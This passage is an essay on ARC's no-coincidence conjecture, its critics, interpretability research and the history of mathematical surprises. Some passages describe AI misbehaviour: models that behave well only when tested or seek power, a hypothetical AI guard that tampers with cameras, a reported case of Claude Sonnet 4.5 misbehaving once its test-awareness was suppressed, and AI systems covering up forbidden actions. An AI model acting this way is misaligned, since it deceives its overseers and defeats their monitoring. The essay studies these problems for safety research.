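Chaitin concluded that these digits are mathematical facts that are true for no reason. They appear in equations about whole numbers as well as in computer programs. In 1987 he published such an equation, with some 17,000 variables and one parameter, k. Whether it has finitely or infinitely many solutions depends on the kth digit of Ω.

Philosophers call a fact with no explanation *brute*. *Extraordinary Types* (Baras 2020) describes two extreme positions on such facts. One is that everything needs an explanation, and the other is that nobody can tell by reflection which facts have one, so we have to find out case by case. Gowers's no-coincidence principle falls between them, because it requires reasons only for outrageous coincidences. Philosophers argue from similar principles. Hartry Field, for example, argued against mind-independent mathematical facts on the ground that the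 match between them and mathematicians' beliefs would be "so striking as to demand explanation" (quoted in *Strike against striking principle*, Baras 2020).

No single digit of Chaitin's Ω is striking, because each is as likely to be 0 as 1 and so carries one bit of surprise either way. The digits can't be striking together either. If the first million contained a regularity that a random sequence would show with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, one could use it to describe those digits in about a thousand fewer bits, and Chaitin's theorem rules out savings beyond a fixed constant. So infinitely many of Ω's digits have no reason for their values, but there are no outrageous coincidences among them.

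Chaitin's result is a problem for broader versions of the principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), another paper from ARC's project, restates Gowers's principle as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. For a digit of Ω, this can be true only if we count "it's 50–50, and there is nothing more to say" as an adequate explanation.

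### Unpredictable is not the same as surprising

The same reply works against Wolfram. If Rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can predict the millionth colour of the middle cell without running the rule, but neither colour would be surprising, whereas a million black cells in a row would be. Irreducibility means that many details have no short derivation, but the no-coincidence principle concerns only facts that look wildly improbable until someone explains them.

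Several readers of ARC's post on the principle were not satisfied with this. One called the general principle "almost certainly false" because some patterns in mathematics hold for an extremely long time before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. The reader argued that it would be an enormous coincidence if the two never happened together.

The reader's example of a late break was Skewes's number. The logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are up to x, has given too high an answer for every large x that anyone has checked. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low an answer for some larger x, and Stanley Skewes later gave an extremely large upper bound on where this first happens. But number theorists can explain both the pattern and its late break. The formula in effect counts the squares of primes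 at half weight along with the primes, which makes its answer too high. The rest of its error is a sum of many waves, which very rarely line up strongly enough to outweigh this excess.

As for long proofs, ARC doesn't require a reason to be a proof. ARC's Winer gives the example of estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If we presume that "even" and "odd" are equally likely and that different numbers are unrelated, then the two counts should differ by something like √(2³⁰) ≈ 33,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the counts stay about this close as the numbers grow, but we can make the estimate without it. Winer claims that when such a presumption fails, there is a more sophisticated argument that accounts for the failure.

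The critic then moved to Wolfram's position that "some things are true simply because they are true", and predicted that the principle would fail for some fraction of all the Collatz-like systems that arise from Turing machines (very simple idealised computers). On this account, mathematicians don't notice the failures because they study the few systems they find beautiful. A typical case is more like an arbitrary cellular automaton that takes 15,000 bits to specify, has run for 15,000 steps without stopping, and will never stop, though there is no reason why it won't.

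Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, answered with a counting argument. If it takes 10 bits to pick out one member of a family, the family has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing something odd, about 10 will do it, and none of these cases needs an explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only when its probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of bits needed to pick out the case.

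This accounts for most of the critic's examples. There are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ automata of 15,000 bits, so some will do very strange things by chance. If each of a thousand Collatz-like rules has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a runaway sequence, we should expect about one of them to do so. By contrast, Gowers's example, e^(π√163), is within 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ of a whole number. That is a coincidence of about 39 bits, from an expression that takes perhaps 20 or 25 bits to write down. Chance is unlikely to produce such a close match from so short an expression, and this one does have an explanation.

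The counting argument shows only that outrageous coincidences don't come from luck, and their actual causes may still be too long to state. A computation might have an improbable property because thousands of features of its rules interact, and describing their combined effect might take at least as much space as a full record of what the computation does. I think this is the best version of the second view, but neither Ω nor Rule 30 is an example of it. Examples would be hard to identify, because a coincidence with no short explanation looks just like one whose short explanation nobody has found yet.

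The counting argument also applies to Wolfram's trained grids. A search through 2ᵏ settings can find a coincidence of about k bits by luck, so there may be no reason a grid does one odd thing except that it survived the search. Luck is a less plausible explanation for large networks. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in all, and saves 10 bits on each of 20 trillion words compared with blind guessing. It saves 2 × 10¹⁴ bits in total, more than ten times what a lucky choice of parameters could supply. There must therefore be a reason for its overall success, though there might be none for any single quirk of a few bits.

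### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC found it hard to argue about such an informal principle, so in 2023 it formulated a precise conjecture, which Eric Neyman presented in *A computational no-coincidence principle* in February 2025. The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit can run backwards. Such a circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

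The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that receives a circuit C and a string of bits π, called the *advice*, and answers within a time polynomial in the size of the circuit (bounded by some fixed power of it). V must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

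Here π serves as the explanation. It identifies whatever structure in C might be responsible for P, and V checks that the structure is there.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all the 3n-bit strings. Computer scientists conjecture that deep enough random reversible circuits are practically indistinguishable from one. Of the 3n bits in an input that ends in n zeros, 2n are free, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. Each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. If we presume that these chances are independent, the probability that it never happens is

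(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ) = e^(−2ⁿ)

| n | Bits in the circuit | Inputs ending in n zeros | Expected violations of P | Chance of none, e^(−2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,024 | 32 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 30 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |

Hilton's counting argument compares the chance that a circuit has P by luck with the number of possible circuits. ARC suggests a recipe for random circuits with n² layers, each made of n randomly wired three-bit gates, with each gate chosen from the 8! = 40,320 reversible ones. For n = 10, the recipe can produce more than 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits, so plenty should have P by luck. For n = 17, it can produce at most about 2¹³⁹⁰⁰⁰ circuits, while the chance of P is about 2⁻¹⁸⁹⁰⁰⁰, so we shouldn't expect any to have P by luck. Larger circuits don't threaten the conjecture either, because luck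 becomes likely only once a circuit takes roughly 2ⁿ bits to describe, and for a circuit that size V has enough time to try all 2²ⁿ inputs.

Many circuits do have P, because circuits can have structure. The simplest example flips every bit, so any input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC also describes a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in zeros, so the probability of P rises to about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and since nothing visible distinguishes them from the ones without P, it will also accept many of those. This is allowed because V, unlike a proof verifier, may wrongly accept up to 1 per cent of random circuits.

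Neyman reports that ARC has looked at small circuits chosen at random from those with property P, and that their structure was obvious at a glance. He adds that this doesn't settle whether the same is true of large circuits. Large circuits are the ones that matter, since a small circuit has little room for a complicated reason why P holds.

### Why earlier versions failed

ARC's first attempts concerned graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. If there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1 in 100, about a million triangles should appear, give or take a few thousand. A graph with far more than ten million would therefore be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that short advice always exists in this setting, but only because the setting wasn't rich enough for interesting structure.

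ARC then turned to circuits with n input bits and a single output bit, with "always outputs 1" as the coincidence. This failed for two reasons. Deep random circuits of the ordinary kind tend to give the same output whatever the input, so always outputting 1 is no surprise. V could also accept without an explanation, by ignoring the advice, running the circuit on a few random inputs and checking that every output was 1.

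The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property of never outputting all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because it would take about 2ⁿ tries to find an input that makes a typical circuit output all zeros. But ordinary circuits still collapse to a constant output, which reversible circuits can't do because they never send two inputs to the same output. The choice of gates also matters. One reader pointed out that a circuit built only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always turns all zeros into all zeros. No such circuit has P, so the conjecture would be trivially true. ARC's recipe avoids this by allowing every reversible three-bit gate.

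### The difference between 99 and 100 per cent

A question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Does C have property P?" is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that the answer is no. Most complexity theorists, including ARC's researchers, believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, then for some questions a "no" is easy to certify but a "yes" is not.

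P is as hard to certify as anything in coNP. Take any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 but none if D(x) = 1. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has P if and only if D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states this backwards.) If V had to reject *every* circuit without P, it would certify that D never outputs 1, and NP would equal coNP. Other simple questions about reversible circuits are just as hard. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) proves this for deciding whether two circuits compute the same function, and so also for deciding whether a circuit leaves every input unchanged.

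The 1 per cent allowance removes this consequence, because it lets V accept circuits with a structure that random circuits rarely have. Random objects can have unusual structure, but few do. For example, almost every long random string of bits has between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent zeros, although some strings are all zeros. V can therefore accept every circuit visibly built from some D in the way just described, whether or not D ever outputs 1.

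The allowance also helps with an objection from logic. Dmitry Vaintrob's *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* describes a circuit that always outputs zero because one of its parts checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis, and the hypothesis is true. To explain the circuit fully, one would have to know that the hypothesis is true. If the circuit instead checks a statement that is true but unprovable, no complete explanation is available. Vaintrob thinks this refutes the most ambitious form of the principle, though he came to find weaker forms interesting. ARC's conjecture is one of the weaker forms, since V can accept the circuit based on its visible design without knowing whether the statement is true.

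### Why a proof is unlikely

If the conjecture is true, ARC expects it to be independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that nobody can prove or refute it from those axioms. A proof would have to show that no circuit of any size has P by chance. Such a circuit is overwhelmingly unlikely, but that doesn't prove that none exists, and there may be no structure from which to derive a proof. The conjecture would then be in the position that many people suspect the Collatz conjecture is in. ARC thinks that people could still find a particular V that very probably works.

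Refuting the conjecture would be very hard too. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, so a refutation would also prove that NP and coNP differ. That would settle one of the most famous problems in computer science, because it implies that P (here the class of problems that computers can solve quickly) differs from NP. The lack of a refutation is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture.

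### Attempts to break it

One reader argued that nobody could prove a counterexample. The counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits that have P but lack short advice, and a proof that they all have P could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that this argument applies only to refutations that exhibit the circuits, and that someone might instead show that every V must miss some circuit, without identifying which one.

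The researcher who writes as awestover published working notes on several possible ways to attack the principle. One uses random logical formulas with so many constraints that almost certainly nothing satisfies them all. Proofs of this in well-studied systems usually have to be exponentially long, so it seems to have no short explanation. The attack fails because a simple count predicts that nothing will satisfy such a formula, which means the result isn't a coincidence. The other attacks failed too, and awestover came to suspect that the principle holds for many systems "for dumb reasons" and fails in general.

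In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona tries to find out how much the conjecture commits ARC to. He starts with a verifier V that wrongly accepts up to 1 per cent of the circuits without P, and turns it into a stricter one. The question "does C lack P although V accepts it?" is in NP, so one can translate it into a question about another circuit, f(C), which lacks P exactly when the answer is yes. The new verifier accepts C only if some advice makes V accept C and some advice makes V accept f(C). Circuits with P pass both tests, while circuits that V wrongly accepts pass the first but may fail the second.

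De Bona has to assume that V catches at least some fixed fraction of the translations in each round. If the fraction were 10 per cent, 88 rounds would bring the error rate from 1 in 100 to below 1 in a million, but the advice and the running time can grow steeply with each round. ARC's researchers found the amplified conjecture plausible with that much growth allowed, but saw no reason why the assumption should hold. They also noted that the rate of growth matters, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. If the advice and running time grew slowly enough as errors became rarer, one could push the error rate below one circuit in total, so that V never erred and NP equalled coNP. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

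Others share his doubts. ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false, and *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which David Matolcsi wrote after leaving ARC, calls the underlying principle dubious, though "at least somewhat plausibly true". As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof, a refutation or a revised statement. ARC stopped working directly on the conjecture before publishing it, but said that if it turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks can be explained and change direction.

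### Advice that exists and advice that someone has

Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle Christiano's second bet. The conjecture implies that good advice exists for every circuit with P, but it does not limit the work needed to find that advice. Suppose someone scrambles the circuit that flips every bit. A record of the scrambling is good advice, because V can repeat the steps and check that they end in the same circuit. If the record is 1,000 bits long, anyone who has to guess it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to try.

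## The third view: explanations may exist, but the search will not reach them

David Matolcsi thinks good explanations may exist, but his main doubt about ARC is that he sees no way for its search to find them. He worked there as a theorist from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had stopped believing in the plan, and gave his reasons in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He compares the plan to building a bridge across the Atlantic. The team studying tiny networks is laying bricks in Liverpool, while the team working out how to use explanations that nobody can yet write down is building the road in New York.

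Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan works at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He also admits that he never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of the plan, thought about it, so ARC may have had answers that he missed. Christiano replied at length in 2026. Matolcsi thanked him but said he no longer followed the work closely enough to argue.

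### A search needs a language

Matolcsi's doubts about the existence claim are fairly mild. ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures, and nearly always found a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement. A few cases left him unconvinced, and the Hadamard conjecture worried him most. It states that for every n divisible by 4, there is an n-by-n grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC found no simple reason why it should be.

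Simple counting even suggests that large grids of this kind should not exist. If we treat different pairs of rows as unrelated, apart from a correction for odd and even numbers, the expected number of such grids drops below one at about 40 rows. Yet people have built grids with hundreds of rows. Matolcsi writes that ARC is now "sort of committed" to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

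He is much more worried about the language in which ARC would write its explanations. An automatic search needs a fixed format for its candidates, and heuristic arguments still have no formal language like the one for proofs. Matolcsi thinks creating one would be a revolution in mathematics, and he calls the prospect "truly frightening". By the time he left, ARC had put the general project aside to concentrate on neural networks.

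Christiano's 2026 replies don't address this objection directly, but it applies to a smaller task in ARC's newer design. The estimator in that design takes advice about one network, so it needs a format for that advice but not a language for every heuristic argument in mathematics. ARC doesn't yet know what that format would be, so the objection still applies.

### "Obama" after "Barack"

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the word "Barack" with "Obama". The reason is that Barack Obama won an election in 2008, which happened because of the state of the country at the time, and so on back through history. The network contains none of this history and only learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". An explanation of the network has to take that empirical regularity as given.

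Matolcsi feared that this exception would be so broad that the rule no longer mattered. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test in which people ask it to. One could call this another regularity in the training data and stop looking for an explanation. But the point of an explanation was to find out whether the model behaves well only because somebody is testing it. ARC would have to separate facts that need no explanation from facts that could hide a deception, and Matolcsi didn't see how it could. He came to think that the project would most likely fail here, because his colleagues tended to put off questions that proved too hard until they had solved the problem of empirical regularities.

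Christiano agrees that the worry was a good one when ARC still planned to take the value of a chess queen as given. He says this plan was "scary" because one might accept "the model tells the truth" on the same grounds. ARC now allows only facts about outside data to count as regularities.

For those facts, Christiano proposes a preference for simplicity instead of a strict cutoff. ARC would learn facts about the data separately, choose the simplest ones that are sufficient, and then derive the network's behaviour from them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network's parameters. "Model M always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as M itself. It might be true of the data if somebody had removed every example on which M misbehaved, but no ordinary learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. Some facts can't be reduced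 to simpler ones. If somebody picks a function at random and lists its values, nothing shorter than the list explains them. But Christiano expects that a model capable of deceiving anyone must do a lot of internal computation, such as planning and remembering, and that its behaviour will follow from that computation together with simpler facts.

This is a good answer as long as facts about the data can't refer to M. Anyone who has the network on a computer can write "M behaves nicely" in three words. The statement is complicated only if whatever represents the data has to contain its own copy of M. Christiano wants to represent these facts with the same flexible methods used to train networks, which would probably require such a copy, but ARC hasn't tried this. He thinks ARC could test the idea quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

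One reader suggested avoiding the problem by having a second neural network generate the inputs and a third judge whether the model's response was catastrophic. How often the model causes a catastrophe would then be a question about computation alone. But the network generating the inputs must itself have learned from real data, so it would contain the same regularities. An ARC researcher who had hoped to leave the matter for later discussed it with others and conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. Any model that people have reason to worry about will have learned from real data.

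### Apples and the Moon

Even with a language and a rule about what to take as given, a search has to decide where to direct its effort. Under the plan that Matolcsi knew, the search would have a budget equal to some percentage of the network's training compute. A scoring rule would reward it for explaining the parts of the network's behaviour that mattered most. The search was supposed to explain every part that could hide a deception before the budget ran out.

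Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation of the network's behaviour is better if it derives both facts from gravity. A search rewarded for this might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the network never learned, and never find anything dangerous. The amount of compute used to train the network doesn't limit how long this could take. But a scoring rule that gave no credit for depth would fail too, because it would not reward the search for breaking "it behaves well in tests" down into "it seeks power" and "behaving well in tests helps it get power". The rule would have to reward explaining why the network behaves as it does, but not explaining why the facts it uses are true.

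Matolcsi doubts that the natural remedy, explaining only what the network itself knows, is well defined. ARC was then studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands. In larger networks, what the network knows about the world may be impossible to separate from how it thinks. There may also be many facts about its thinking that the network doesn't know, just as people don't know why they have many of their habits. A search could spend all its effort on these facts as easily as on physics.

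ARC also had the idea of starting from the catastrophe and working backwards. A weaker model that people trust might be able to detect any catastrophic action by a stronger one, if given a very long time to evaluate each action. This would be too slow for everyday use, but researchers could treat the two models as a single computation and look for an explanation of why the weaker model almost never flags an action. Tracing the connections back from the weaker model's output should then lead the search to the relevant parts of the stronger model. Matolcsi says that ARC had no method for tracing these connections.

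Matolcsi wasn't persuaded by the comparison with gradient descent, which needs no instructions about what to memorise and what to derive. Gradient descent gives capacity to whatever improves the network's performance, and it didn't much surprise him that this works. But a hidden plan to deceive might not affect performance in training. The search for explanations would have to cover that plan while ignoring countless other things that don't affect performance either, and he couldn't see what signal would distinguish the plan from the rest.

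Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to choose. Its single explanation should cover all the structure in the network and leave the rest to the estimator's running time, so nobody has to direct the search to the dangerous parts. If the network has learned to deceive, the mechanism for deception is part of its structure, and the explanation should include it.

This removes the dilemma about rewards but requires much more. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious", and says that they move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The search has to succeed on the whole network, and the explanation it finds could still leave out the machinery behind a rare behaviour. The estimator would then need more running time to compensate, and Christiano's reply sets no limit on how much.

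The problem of apples and the Moon now arises for the model of the data. Christiano agrees that ARC still has to decide which facts about the world to learn, and he wants roughly the facts that the network has learned. He proposes training the data model to predict the quantities that determine how well the network performs. If that works, training would push the data model toward learning about gravity about as strongly as it pushed the network, and the search would not pursue physics that is irrelevant to the network's performance. The comparison with gradient descent is more convincing here, because ordinary training already solves a similar problem.

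The new design also makes one of Matolcsi's practical worries harder to avoid. An explanation that grows alongside a network has to be there from the start of training. If ARC took its finished method to a company that was still adapting a network trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask the company to train a new one from scratch. Matolcsi understood ARC to think this could be fatal to the plan. Christiano's single explanation would also have to explain a network's general ability to predict text, and do so well enough that it could later be turned into an explanation of any particular behaviour. Matolcsi found that task daunting too.

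### Shelves, tools and diamonds

Networks increasingly use things outside themselves. If a network solves problems by running Python code, it succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web, it succeeds partly because of what people have put there. ARC used to answer that an explanation should contain as much information about such things as the network does. Matolcsi could not reconcile this with ARC's other aim, which was to explain the network's actual success rather than the network's own estimate of it.

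Christiano replies that ARC is trying to explain the real success, and that the explanation may use facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns the right answer when somebody types in an expression. ARC would learn these facts from data along with the others, so the data model would have to include more.

Explanations that appeal to somebody's goals are harder to deal with. For example, there will be food on the supermarket's shelves tomorrow because the shop employs competent people whose job is to put it there. Few customers know where the food comes from or how it travels, and in a world full of people and machines with goals, there may be no other short way to explain most events. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and the cameras show the diamond safe in its vault. "The AI wants the cameras to show the diamond, and it is good at getting what it wants" explains the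 picture equally well whether the diamond is safe or it is gone and the AI has tampered with the cameras. Matolcsi never found out how much of this kind of explanation ARC would allow.

The rule that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation excludes this shortcut for the guard itself, because the guard is a network and any account of what it does has to go through its internal workings. The rule doesn't help if the guard hires people or designs another AI to do the job. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi about this case and limits his claim accordingly. He says that the first AI would itself be uncertain whether it could trust the second, and that ARC's methods carry no guarantee about systems that later AIs build. ARC would offer its methods to AI researchers, whether human or artificial.

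Matolcsi and Christiano nearly agree about what would change their minds. Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for realistic networks too. Success on one task would persuade him less. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably fail in settings like these. They disagree about how much difficulty would remain after a success. Matolcsi suspects that these exercises leave out the hardest questions, while Christiano thinks they contain the hard part.

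### Half a change of mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in the spring of 2024, began with a more basic objection and later withdrew part of it. He thought that ARC was trying to merge logic and statistics because some examples happened to involve both. Cats' coats also show predictable randomness, he remarked, and nobody concludes that there must be a joint theory of statistics and cats. A simple example is the share of whole numbers that are divisible by both 4 and 6. Presuming independence gives 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, but the true share is 1/12, because multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Among even numbers the two conditions are independent, which gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the even numbers, or 1/12 of all numbers. Showing this takes only ordinary arithmetic, not a special theory of heuristic arguments.

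Vaintrob reconsidered after the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him in a new way. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 far more often than a random function would. Part of the reason may be statistical. For example, the last layer might contain more OR gates than AND gates, which tilts the output towards 1. The rest may be a logical fact about what one component computes. A complete explanation needs both, and Vaintrob now thinks that how to combine them is an interesting question.

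He still holds part of the objection. He says each presumption of independence is a mathematical claim that somebody has to justify for the circuit in question, and he once sketched an argument that adding heuristic arguments to logic can't produce anything more than ordinary logic, perhaps with extra axioms. But he now thinks this matters less than he used to think, because the study of whole-number solutions to equations can also express any statement of logic, yet it has useful methods of its own.

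Vaintrob changed his mind about whether heuristic explanations are worth studying, but he still doubts that a search can always find them. A circuit may behave surprisingly for a reason that nobody can guess without a secret key, and he doesn't expect heuristic arguments to get around cryptography. He advised ARC to spend less time on universal claims and more on particular systems with particular assumptions. He turned to statistical physics, where researchers have long experience working out which parts of a large system they can treat as independent.

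### Two teams change course

Many more people have worked on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a neural network by taking it apart into pieces that people can understand and showing how the pieces produce its behaviour. Two of the largest AI companies have teams that do this work, and both have moved away from the goal of a complete account. Only their doubts about whether a complete account is possible count as evidence for the third view. Their other reasons concern what the world needs soon.

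In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach to them, but they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. Nanda was blunter in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview with Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that networks are too messy for him to see a realistic way to the robust guarantees some people want.

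The team puts more weight on usefulness. It thinks AI as capable as people could arrive fairly soon, and it has seen partial understanding solve real problems. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared never to misbehave in the company's existing alignment tests but had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signal for "this is a test", which did not require a complete explanation of the network, and the model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that this simple intervention had worked better than more complex methods.

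One critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that researchers who insist on a practical use within ten years will miss discoveries of that kind. Nanda and his colleagues grant that this might be true and want part of the field to continue open-ended work. But they expect that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

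A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, and now favours work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Most of the reasons the update gives are about urgency. Newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write is likely to catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this silent reasoning than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. These reasons would be just as strong if Christiano were right, because an explanation found in three years can't help investigate an incident this month.

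Lindsey also argues from feasibility. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating a model's internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic builds monitors on it, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator. One copy of the model describes an internal state in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the state from those words alone, and the pair is trained to bring the rebuilt state close to the original. The text can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when its output doesn't mention this. But the text describes a state without deriving the model's behaviour from its parameters, so it isn't the kind of explanation ARC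 is looking for.

The evidence that a complete account is infeasible is mixed. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe a serious obstacle to reading a network like a computer program. Even with a perfect list of the concepts a network uses, the connections between those concepts would have to share a channel with too few dimensions. This can create strong connections that look like part of the mechanism but do nothing useful. Other researchers have become more hopeful. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, find that individual neurons can be useful for safety work without further training.

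This dispute is about what people can read, but ARC's kind of explanation doesn't need to be readable by people. Readable neurons wouldn't be enough for ARC either, because someone could label every neuron correctly and still be unable to calculate how often the network will fail.

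## What the history of mathematics shows, and whether it is a fair sample

The table gives dates for eight surprises that we can use to test Christiano's appeal to history. Four come from number theory and algebra, and people first saw the other four in computations. "Reason" is the year when somebody first offered an account from which the phenomenon follows at least approximately. Choosing that year is often a matter of judgement.

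| Surprise | Noticed | Reason | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes near x have a density of about 1/ln x (the prime number theorem) | about 1792 | 1859 | 1896 |
| Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave 1 (Chebyshev's bias) | 1853 | by 1918 | 2026, for Chebyshev's weighted count |
| The simplex method solves planning problems far faster than its worst case | about 1950 | 1982 | 2001, for slightly altered problems |
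| A simulated chain of springs returns to its starting state (Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou) | 1955 | 1965 | partial |
| Different formulas become chaotic at the same rate (Feigenbaum's constants) | 1975 | 1976 | 1982 |
| A series from number theory matches the dimensions of a giant symmetry group (monstrous moonshine) | 1978 | 1984 | 1992 |
| Langton's ant builds a regular "highway" after a long chaotic start | about 1986 | none | none |
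| Consecutive primes avoid repeating a last digit | by 2011 | 2011 | none |

The first row is typical of the older cases. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1849 that he had worked out the density of the primes as a boy (Granville and Martin, *Prime Number Races*). His rule leads to the logarithmic integral, which overestimates the number of primes up to 10²² by 1.9 billion, about one part in a hundred billion. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the count to the zeros of a function, now called the zeta function, and predicted a correction for the squares of primes. At 10²² this correction turns the overestimate into an underestimate of about 127 million. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently used Riemann's function to prove the density rule in 1896, after people had been confident of it for a century.

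### Chebyshev's bias after the Riemann hypothesis

In a letter of March 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev reported that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those leaving remainder 1. Up to 10,000, there are 619 primes in the first group and 609 in the second. The second group first takes the lead at 26,861, but the counts are level again at 26,863, the next prime, which leaves remainder 3. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often.

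The bias comes from the squares of odd primes, which all leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. If each of these squares is counted as half a prime, the totals for remainders 1 and 3 are equal apart from fluctuations. The primes with remainder 1 therefore fall short by about half the number of primes up to √x, or roughly √x/ln x. At 10,000 this formula gives 10.9, and the actual lead of the primes with remainder 3 is 10. At 100,000 it gives 27.5, and the lead is 25. It is less accurate at 50,000, where it gives 20.7 and the lead is 34, because the fluctuations can be as large as the bias.

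ARC cited Chebyshev's bias in 2025 as an outrageous coincidence that people understand heuristically but can prove only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, that also covers the related functions, including the one that Chebyshev's bias requires, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof of the original hypothesis the next day.

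The proof settles Chebyshev's original claim. He gave each prime p the weight e^(−p/N), so that primes far beyond N hardly count, and said that the lead of the remainder-3 primes grows without limit as N grows. G. H. Hardy, Littlewood and Edmund Landau showed that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for the function above, so it is now a theorem. Neroli (2026) also proves, in *On the Fujii conjectures*, that with this weight the remainder-3 primes lead at every N. This depends on how smoothly the weight falls off. If we use e^(−(p/N)ᵃ) instead, larger values of a cut the primes off more sharply, and beyond a ≈ 20.4 the remainder-3 primes lose and regain the lead infinitely often, contrary to Akio Fujii's 1988 conjecture that the bias would survive for every a.

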